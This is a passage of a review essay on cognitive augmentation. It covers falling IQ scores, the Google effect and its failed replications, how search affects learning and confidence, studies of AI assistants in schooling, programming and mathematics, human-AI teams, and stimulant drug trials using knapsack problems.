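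If *g* had risen and nothing else had changed, the tests most closely related to *g* would have improved most. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) checked this in *To g or Not to g?*, using records of 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, tested as children between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points per decade, but on eight of the eleven tests the change was larger or smaller than a rise in *g* would produce. Picture and puzzle tests tended to improve more than expected, and vocabulary less. The European study of older people also found no sign that *g* had risen.

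Some researchers call such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues disagree, because they regard *g* as a statistical summary rather than intelligence itself. They point out that iodine deficiency and brain injury also affect some abilities more than others, and nobody calls that damage hollow. This is a good reply to the claim that the gains are worthless, but it doesn't show that people became better at thinking in general.

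### Where scores have fallen

The rise has slowed or reversed in several rich countries. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, scores in Finland rose until 1997 and then fell, and Danish scores began to decline in the early 2000s. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) reports that the average score of Norwegian men born in 1991 was five points below that of men born in 1975, and even three points below that of men born in 1962. An American study described in ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* found that overall scores fell over 13 years, most steeply among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.

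TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* explains that both the rise and the fall in Norwegian scores appear when researchers compare brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the cause must be something in their surroundings that changed between one birth and the next. This counts against the view of some researchers that scores fell because less intelligent people had more children.

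Norway's armed forces have used the same test of shape puzzles, word similarities and mathematical problems since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the recent decline in scores came mainly from the words and the mathematics, and did not reflect a fall in general ability. Words that were common in 1954 may have become unfamiliar, an explanation the Nordic review cites along with people's growing reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. Conscripts who grew up with calculators have had less practice at doing arithmetic themselves, much as the students with reminders had less practice at remembering.

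## Search engines

Search engines may reduce people's practice at remembering facts, much as calculators seem to have reduced their practice at arithmetic. The best-known evidence is *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper in *Science* by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who concluded that people forget what they expect to be able to look up and remember where to find it instead. Journalists and researchers now call this the Google effect.

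The idea builds on Wegner's earlier theory of transactive memory, in which each person stores some of the information and knows who has the rest. The Wilson Quarterly's *Internet Hasn't So Much Diminished Our Memory as Tweaked It* gives the example of a wife who remembers the family's Social Security numbers and a husband who remembers when the cars need an oil change. Together they remember more than either could alone, as long as each knows what to ask the other. According to Columbia News' *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*, Sparrow and her colleagues thought the internet had become a primary partner of this kind. The comparison isn't exact, because people who use a search engine don't have to remember anything for it in return.

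### The four experiments

All four experiments used trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain.

| Experiment | What students did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered easy or hard questions, then identified the colours of printed words | They were slower with computer-related words, especially after hard questions |
| 2 | Typed statements, believing that the computer would either save or erase them, then wrote down what they remembered | They recalled more if they expected the computer to erase the statements |
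| 3 | Typed statements and saw after each one whether the computer had saved or erased it, then tried to recognise them | They recognised erased statements better than saved ones |
| 4 | Typed statements that the computer saved in one of six folders, then tried to recall the statements and the folders | They remembered the folder more often than the statement |

The first experiment adapted the Stroop task, a standard test of attention. Students saw words in red or blue and pressed a key for the colour of each one, while holding a six-digit number in mind. If a word's meaning holds someone's attention, they take slightly longer to respond to its colour. Sparrow and her colleagues reasoned that students who had just failed to answer a hard question would be thinking about computers, so "Google" would slow them down more than "Nike".

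The evidence that people remember where information is kept comes from the fourth experiment. But the students had to recall the statements without help, while the question about the folder mentioned the statement's subject and had only six possible answers. That makes the folder easier to remember, whatever people think about computers.

The British Psychological Society pointed out that the experiments did not involve the internet, and that the results might have been similar if the students had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends.

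### Failures to replicate the first experiment

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, tried to repeat 21 experiments and succeeded with 13. They generally chose the first experiment in each paper that had found a statistically significant effect, so they tested only the colour task from the Google paper. This task compared how quickly people responded to computer words and other words after hard questions.

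With 104 participants, the difference was in the expected direction but had a p-value of 0.265. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Camerer and colleagues then recruited more people, bringing the total to 234. The p-value was then 0.449, and the estimated effect was about a seventh of the original size. They would have had about an 81 per cent chance of detecting a true effect half as large as the original.

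Sparrow and Liu had not answered requests for materials before the replication, and Wegner had died in 2013. Sparrow replied once the results were out. In the original, students memorised a new six-digit number before every word, but in the replication they kept one number in mind throughout. The replication also showed each word more often and excluded responses where people pressed the wrong key. Sparrow added that the original experiment dated from 2006 and that its computer words, from a list that included "Altavista" and "Lycos", were obsolete. Camerer and colleagues reanalysed their data to account for the repeated words and the wrong keys, and still found no effect. They thought the change to the number task was an implausible explanation for the failed replication, but could not rule it out.

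*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) then reported a version of the experiment that took account of most of Sparrow's objections. Participants memorised a new number before each word, saw each word only once, and responded to up-to-date words such as "WhatsApp". After hard questions, they responded to computer words in 821 milliseconds on average and to other words in 825. After easy questions, they were slower with computer words, the opposite of the predicted pattern. The p-value was 0.301, and the data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

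That analysis covered 89 of the 117 people tested, because Hesselmann decided after collecting the data to exclude those older than 44. Including everyone made the evidence against the effect stronger. Shaw (2022) reported another failed replication in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. It reported 46 participants, but the original researchers later said there had been 69. Its main result compared "Google" and "Yahoo" with "Target" and "Nike", without explaining why it used only these four words. Since students saw each word once after each set of questions, the comparison depended on very few key presses per person. The original result may well have been due to chance. Even if it was real, a slow response to the word "Google" would be weak evidence of how well anyone remembers facts.

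### Do people forget what a computer has saved?

The replications of the colour task tested only whether hard questions make people think of computers, not whether people remember saved information less well. KQED's *Recent studies on the “Google effect” add to evidence* nevertheless describes the 2018 replication as if it had cast doubt on the Google effect in general.

Other researchers have tested this, with mixed results. KQED reports that scholars at a 2018 psychology conference described repeatedly failing to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did find this effect, but only when participants had first used their saved notes in a practice round. In the main test the researchers made the save feature fail, and participants remembered less if they had expected to have their notes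 than if they had not.

McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* treats the need for a practice round as a problem, because Sparrow and her colleagues found the effect without one. This is a fair criticism of the original experiment, but the practice round also makes the finding easier to understand. People have little reason to rely on an unfamiliar program just because it displays a message that something was saved. Magen and Tomer-Offen's students, who forgot so much when they lost their word lists, had also used two earlier lists successfully. So people probably remember less of what they trust an aid to keep, whether the aid is a computer file or a notebook.

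Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, conducted a meta-analysis of 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants. They reported a moderate and statistically significant average effect, but did not give the figure in their text. Individual results ranged from 0.85 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 4.38 in the expected one. An effect of 4.38 standard deviations is larger than the gap between an average person and someone with an IQ of 160, so it almost certainly reflects something unusual about that study.

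More seriously, the 35 comparisons measured different things. Some of the studies tested whether having a smartphone nearby disrupts working memory, whether students do worse when they read an exam on a screen, or whether a phone app can train older people's memories. An average of such different results doesn't measure how much people forget because they can look something up.

Some of the conclusions also lack support. Gong and Yang state that the effect is more likely on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but they report no test of either claim. They also conclude from a coefficient of −1.04 that North Americans are more susceptible. But they scored a stronger Google effect as positive, so a negative coefficient would normally mean a weaker effect in North America than in the comparison region. They acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished studies and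 that their check for publication bias was limited. The meta-analysis therefore adds little to the individual experiments.

### Learning less by searching

In five experiments reported in *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021), people studied for a quiz they knew was coming, either by searching online for information or by receiving the same information directly. For example, some participants who searched had to find a particular page about autism treatments on the American Psychological Association's website and copy its address to prove they had reached it.

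The searchers scored lower, although they had found the same text. They also scored lower than people who reached the text by clicking a link, so reading on a website was not the cause. Yet they were at least as confident as the others that they had mastered the material, and in some experiments more confident.

Fisher and colleagues think that searching reminds people how easily they could find the information again, so they store less of it. Searching may also interrupt their reading. In a doctoral dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, Eliseev (2022) found that searching did not improve learning, and harmed it when it disrupted people's attempts to take in the material. A better search engine might reduce the interruptions, but it would make the information even easier to find again, so people might store even less of it.

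People can avoid some of the loss by thinking before they search. KQED describes an experiment in which people who attempted a programming problem before using Google did better than people who could search immediately. The benefit was greater for those with programming experience. In a later study by the same researchers, people again remembered more when they thought first, but four out of five preferred to search first.

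These results matter to teachers because teachers can give a class the right text. Outside school, people who don't search will often never see the information, and so would learn less than the searchers did. The experiments therefore don't show that access to search engines makes people less knowledgeable overall.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People who search also seem to overestimate what they know about other subjects. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported nine experiments on this in *Searching for Explanations*. In one, described by the British Psychological Society, some of the 202 participants used the internet to answer questions such as why golf balls have dimples, and the others answered without it. Everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as how tornadoes form, without looking anything up. The people who had searched gave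 themselves higher ratings.

According to WVTF's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), Fisher checked whether the searchers were more confident to begin with or had learned more from what they read. The groups' ratings did not differ before the task, and Fisher ran another experiment designed to ensure that both groups saw the same information. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

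*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the basic result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of search results with short extracts before reading the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the extracts make the full text feel familiar, and that people mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

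Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, confirmed that searching once makes people more likely to search again, but found no conclusive evidence that it changes how they judge their own knowledge. Eliseev found that searching raises confidence when it feels easy and lowers it when it feels difficult, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, people who wrote down their own answers before using Google were less confident afterwards than those who went straight to Google. Searching therefore seems to inflate people's confidence mainly when they find answers quickly and have not first noticed what they don't know.

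### How much searching helps

Memory studies test what people still know without a search engine, but to measure augmentation, researchers have to let people use one. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* compared people's answers to health questions before and after they searched the web. The counts for 905 answers were as follows.

| | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
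|---|---|---|
| **Right before searching** | 589 | 47 |
| **Wrong before searching** | 161 | 108 |

After people searched, the share of right answers rose from 70 to 83 per cent, with more than three corrections for every new mistake. Some people may have corrected themselves just because they thought about the question again, so searching may account for less than the full 13-percentage-point gain.

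After searching, people gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. They were confident in 96 per cent of their right answers, up from 62 per cent before searching, and in 82 per cent of their wrong ones, up from 55 per cent.

The benefit of searching depends on what people already know. In two experiments on mental health, *Consulting Dr. Google* found that searching improved people's knowledge of social phobia, a less familiar disorder, but not of depression or anorexia. Searching did not make people feel more prepared to make a decision about their health, even when they had learned something.

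It also depends on what they find. In one experiment in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people judged whether a news article was true, looked for evidence online, and then judged the article again. The research found that searching online to check a false article can make people more likely to believe it.

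## AI assistants

A search engine finds existing text, which the user still has to read, judge and apply. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can do all of this. It runs on a model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text, and answers requests in ordinary language with explanations, essays, computer code or mathematical proofs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, point out that people offload memory to search engines and computation to calculators, but can offload reasoning to an assistant.

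It can be hard to tell whether an AI assistant has augmented someone or just done the job for them. Suppose a student uses one to write a good essay. The essay may be better than anything the student could have written alone. The student may also have become a better writer, or a worse one for lack of practice. And the assistant might have produced an equally good essay from the title alone, in which case the student added nothing. Output with the tool, ability without it and the human's contribution can change in different directions, and most studies measure only one of them. As a rough test, the assistant has replaced the person at a task if the two together do no better than the assistant by itself.

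Companies release new models every few months, so nearly all the studies below tested models that are now out of date. Results about output and the human's contribution go out of date quickly because they depend on how good the assistant is. Results about learning may last longer, because if people learn less when they skip practice, a better assistant makes practice easier to skip.

### More code, but not as many more releases

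Much of the best evidence on output comes from programming, because software companies keep a record of every change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

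To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when someone started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users in early 2026. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused it, but the researchers couldn't confirm this from the data, so they estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier level in total. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of them significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

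The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, partly because productive people have more reason to use the tools. Monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The developers also used Cursor, an AI code editor. The study examined the releases of three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), but the company's logs don't record which models each developer used.

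Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. By the end, humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure would miss faults that take years to cause trouble.

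Pull requests are also only a step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from GitHub Copilot, which began in 2022 by suggesting the next few words of code, to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out whole tasks. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

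| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases excludes agents that work without supervision because those agents can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

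Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the idea of weak links. Someone still has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and more code is of limited use if that person works no faster. Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when extra code is useless without extra human effort and large when either will do. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. A standard formula shows what this means in a simple case where code and human effort count equally and both start at 1:

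output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Even with unlimited code, doubling output would take nearly 60 per cent more human effort. The real process has several such stages, and the gain can shrink at each one.

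The number of new apps released rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, which might be where AI helps most.

Eastwood reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. The company of He and colleagues had already started to do this by handing much of its reviewing to AI. If that works, output will rise further and people will be less involved in producing it.

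The size of the gain also depends on the work. A paper by He and colleagues cites controlled trials in which AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster on separate tasks, and another, using tools from early 2025, in which it made experienced developers 19 per cent slower on open-source projects they knew well. In the paper's own data, AI raised output by 44 per cent in recently created projects but by only 12 per cent in those from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. According to an O'Reilly article, METR, the research group behind the trial that found a slowdown, tried to measure the effect again. It concluded that the tools had become more useful, but that so many enthusiastic developers now refuse to work without AI that a fair comparison is nearly impossible.

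### When the assistant is taken away

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in autumn 2023 that measured what nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school could do with an AI assistant and what they could do without it. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

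During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain GPT-4 assistant, much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version of the same model. Teachers had given it the right answers and a list of common mistakes, and had instructed it to offer hints without revealing the solution.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
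| Plain assistant | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

The plain assistant raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, or 0.2 standard deviations. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks. A school that judged the tools only by practice scores would have considered both very successful.

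Pupils also misjudged how the assistants affected their learning. Those with the plain assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Both versions narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils' practice scores, as notes do in memory experiments, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

In the trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (final version 2025), GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so its errors might have misled pupils. But pupils did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when GPT-4 tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think learning suffered mainly because pupils asked for answers instead of working them out. A current model would rarely get school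 mathematics wrong, but pupils would still be tempted to ask it for answers. The exam came right after the practice, so the trial doesn't show how much pupils remembered months later.

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 people, those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those given no help. Hints written by human tutors did not produce significantly different gains. These results don't conflict with the Turkish study, because the pupils without AI there had their notes and textbooks. An assistant that gives hints is probably better than nothing and roughly as good as a textbook.

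### Skills and persistence

More recent trials have tested adults. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some could ask GPT-5 for help. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could just type "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve.

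People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these problems, against 74 per cent for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many. But the first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that test by asking GPT-5. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. Among 585 people, the gap narrowed to 71 against 77 per cent, again 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

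How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI, and those who had an assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. These groups had done equally well beforehand. Still, people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it were probably more determined than most.

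Differences in practice and motivation could explain the results, so the study doesn't show that a quarter of an hour with GPT-5 damaged anyone's grasp of fractions. The comparison group had just solved eleven problems by themselves, so they were in better practice. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and people who had just been given the answers may not have felt like making an effort. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading the results as evidence about all tasks.

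In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, the group with the assistant took about 23 minutes and the other group 25, which was not a significant difference, but the assistant group scored around 50 per cent in a quiz on what they had just done, compared with 65 per cent for the others. InfoQ reports that people who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored under 40 per cent.

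Anthropic sells an AI coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the trial had only 52 participants, so the groups who used AI in a particular way were tiny. The engineers also had to learn Trio for a quiz, while at work they might never need to use it without AI. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke complains that people treat the trial as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber, and compares the trial's design with that of an earlier and more famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

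In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. Scalp electrodes showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, and most of that group could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, nine former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and nine people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections than people who had been writing unaided all along.

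The study can't support newspapers' claims that ChatGPT harms the brain. Brain activity normally falls when a task gets easier, and would presumably fall in someone who used a calculator for long division. The electrodes measured brain activity during the writing, not what the brain was capable of. Only the last session bears on lasting effects, and it compared nine people writing unaided for the first time in the study with people who had done so repeatedly. The finding that people could not quote an essay they had hardly written is more convincing, but it resembles the finding that people remember less of what they trust a computer to keep.

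A larger trial could separate effort from ability more clearly. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the eye movements and brain activity of 160 students while they write an essay with or without GPT-4. The trial would still measure effort during only one essay.

### Using an assistant to think or to avoid thinking

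Several of these trials found that people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. Zhu and colleagues call the first habit autonomous offloading, in which people compare the assistant's ideas with their own and decide for themselves. In dependent offloading, people let the assistant structure the reasoning and accept the result with little checking. Someone can do a lot of both. Among 589 students and young professionals who answered three rounds of questions, the two habits were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

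Dependent offloading was associated with enjoying the work less and being more likely to let AI decide what matters. People who reported these also rated their creativity, judgement and ability to work alone lower. Autonomous offloading was associated with more enjoyment and higher ratings. Both habits seemed equally helpful at the time, so people may not notice when they slip from one to the other.

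The survey asked people to rate their own abilities rather than testing them, and the Turkish pupils show how badly people can judge what they have learned with AI. People who already lack confidence might also delegate more. Since participants used whatever assistants they liked, the results can't be attributed to any particular model. The distinction is useful mainly because the trials support it, although all but the Turkish trial also let people choose how to use the assistant. The Turkish trial randomly assigned classes to an assistant that gave answers or one that gave hints, and the hints removed the harm.

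Some writers argue that delegating to AI gradually destroys mental abilities. In *Outsourcing cognition*, Jose, Joseph and colleagues (2025) divide offloading into assistive, substitutive and disruptive kinds, and warn that teenagers who delegate too early may never fully develop planning and self-control. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, and it wrongly cites the failed replication of the Google colour task as evidence that people remember where information is stored. Its worry about teenagers is reasonable, but testing it would require following the same children for years.

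It is also unknown how far the losses spread. The trials tested people on nearly the same tasks they had practised, so they did not measure general intelligence. Rismanchian, a researcher whom FutureEd interviewed about a 2026 study of mathematics students, fears that people are also letting AI think for them in writing and science.

### Chess players and their computers

What people add is easiest to see in chess, where results are hard to dispute and computers overtook people early. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before, but this match ended 3–3. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

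In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Human-computer teams beat the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess. The result was close to what Engelbart had hoped for, and for years people cited it as a model for working with AI.

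As the programs improved, the advantage disappeared. By the late 2010s, a grandmaster who overruled the best program was usually making a mistake. The change is hard to date exactly because nobody ran regular controlled comparisons. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, but nearly every game at the top level is a draw, so a human has little room to make a difference.

A person who helps a machine make decisions can become a hindrance as the machine improves, even if the person gets no worse. Suppose a machine makes the right choice in 90 cases out of 100. A human partner corrects half of its ten mistakes, which gains five, but wrongly overrules one in twenty of its good choices, which loses four or five. The pair does slightly better than the machine alone. If the machine improves to 98 out of 100 and the human stays the same, the human fixes one mistake and makes about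 five. The human can keep helping only by overruling the machine less often as it gets better, and eventually by leaving it alone.

### People paired with AI

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern outside chess in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options, such as spotting fake reviews. Results looked better for tasks in which people created something, though the analysis included far fewer of those.

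The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used programs built for one kind of decision instead of assistants like ChatGPT. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how well a person does with a current model. The pattern is more likely to last, and as models overtake people at more tasks, more tasks fall into the group where involving a person made the results worse.

Later experiments often leave out the test that would settle this, which is an AI working alone. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent. Teams with AI made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people made better images. No AI worked alone, so the experiment shows that an AI can be a more productive partner than a person, but not whether the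 AI would have done as well without a human partner. It also used agents from early 2025 or before.

### The minimum spanning tree

In mathematics, some people now say outright how little they contributed. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, a famous problem in computer science. A company faces this problem when it wants to connect a group of towns by cable and must choose the links that reach every town for the lowest total cost. Any method has to read the list of possible links, so ideally its running time grows only in proportion to the length of that list.

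Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier method without randomness missed the ideal by a factor that grows extremely slowly, while a method that made random choices reached it. Whether a method without randomness could also reach it had been an open question for decades. Aaronson's wife Dana had spent about two years on the problem before Khanna, Putterman and Song answered it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by the OpenAI model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

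Little more than a year earlier, in September 2025, Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described getting help with a proof from GPT-5. He thought it almost certainly could not write a whole research paper, but could help a researcher who was stuck and otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison, 2025). He saw that its first attempt was wrong, told it why, and went through several rounds with it, as he might with a graduate student.

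Both kinds of collaboration still exist. *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026), on a related problem, credits ChatGPT with tightening one analysis and helping to develop two proofs. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the ideas behind two main theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and checked the results themselves. These are the researchers' own accounts, and people may not remember who first had an idea in a long conversation. But mathematicians usually have reason to claim ideas as their own, which makes Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement easy to believe.

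The three were augmented in the broad sense, since with the model they solved a problem they had not solved without it. But the model found the main ideas, so it was closer to Ashby's intelligence amplifier than to the computer that helps Engelbart's architect. The case also fails the rough test for augmentation if someone with less expertise could have got the same proof by typing in the same problem. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear how much the authors' knowledge helped them choose the problem or direct the model.

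Even checking proofs may not remain a human job. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the quickest routes through a network, comes with files for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Aaronson notes that this certifies a proof to a higher standard than mathematicians normally require of a journal article. Simplifying and clarifying a proof is harder to hand over, because the purpose is to help other people understand it. A model can write the explanation, but people still have to follow it to learn any mathematics from it.

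## Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs and electrical stimulation act on the brain itself, so they can't do someone's work for them as an AI assistant can. Most of the research on drugs concerns three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) and dexamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Healthy students and workers also take these drugs hoping to think better. A dose wears off within a day, so any gain lasts only while people keep taking the drug.

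Most experiments with these drugs use short tests, such as remembering a list of words. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used problems that require planning and found that stimulants made people work harder but less effectively.

### The knapsack experiment

In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable combination without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are four items.

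| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £66 | £11 |
| B | 5 kg | £50 | £10 |
| C | 5 kg | £45 | £9 |
| D | 3 kg | £24 | £8 |

One obvious method starts with the highest value per kilogram and works down the list, skipping anything that doesn't fit. This gives A and D, worth £90. But B and C together weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth £95. Someone who has packed A and D must take both out to reach the best answer, which temporarily lowers the total. Bowman and colleagues used problems with 10 or 12 items, and 12 items have 4,096 possible combinations. The screen showed the total weight and value, so people didn't have to add them up.

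Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took a different capsule, containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dexamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The capsules looked identical, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was which. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results on the drugs with the same person's results on the placebo. People get better with practice, so the researchers divided the volunteers into four groups that took the capsules in different orders. Ninety minutes after taking each capsule, the volunteers tried eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

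Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. On the drugs, the average value of what they packed fell slightly, though they put in more effort than on placebo (see the estimates below).

| Drug | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dexamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds | 1.9 |

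The increases for modafinil could be due to chance. According to Good Morning America, people took about 50 per cent longer on methylphenidate. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems with the drug as on the hardest ones without it.

Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average value gained per move. In the example above, someone who packs B and then C reaches the best answer in two moves, gaining an average of half its value per move. Someone who packs A and D first, then swaps them for B and C, reaches the same answer in six moves, gaining a sixth of its value per move. All three drugs lowered this measure by about as much as making the problems one and a half steps harder, on a scale where the hardest was four steps above the easiest. On the drugs, people's first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were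 choosing less systematically.

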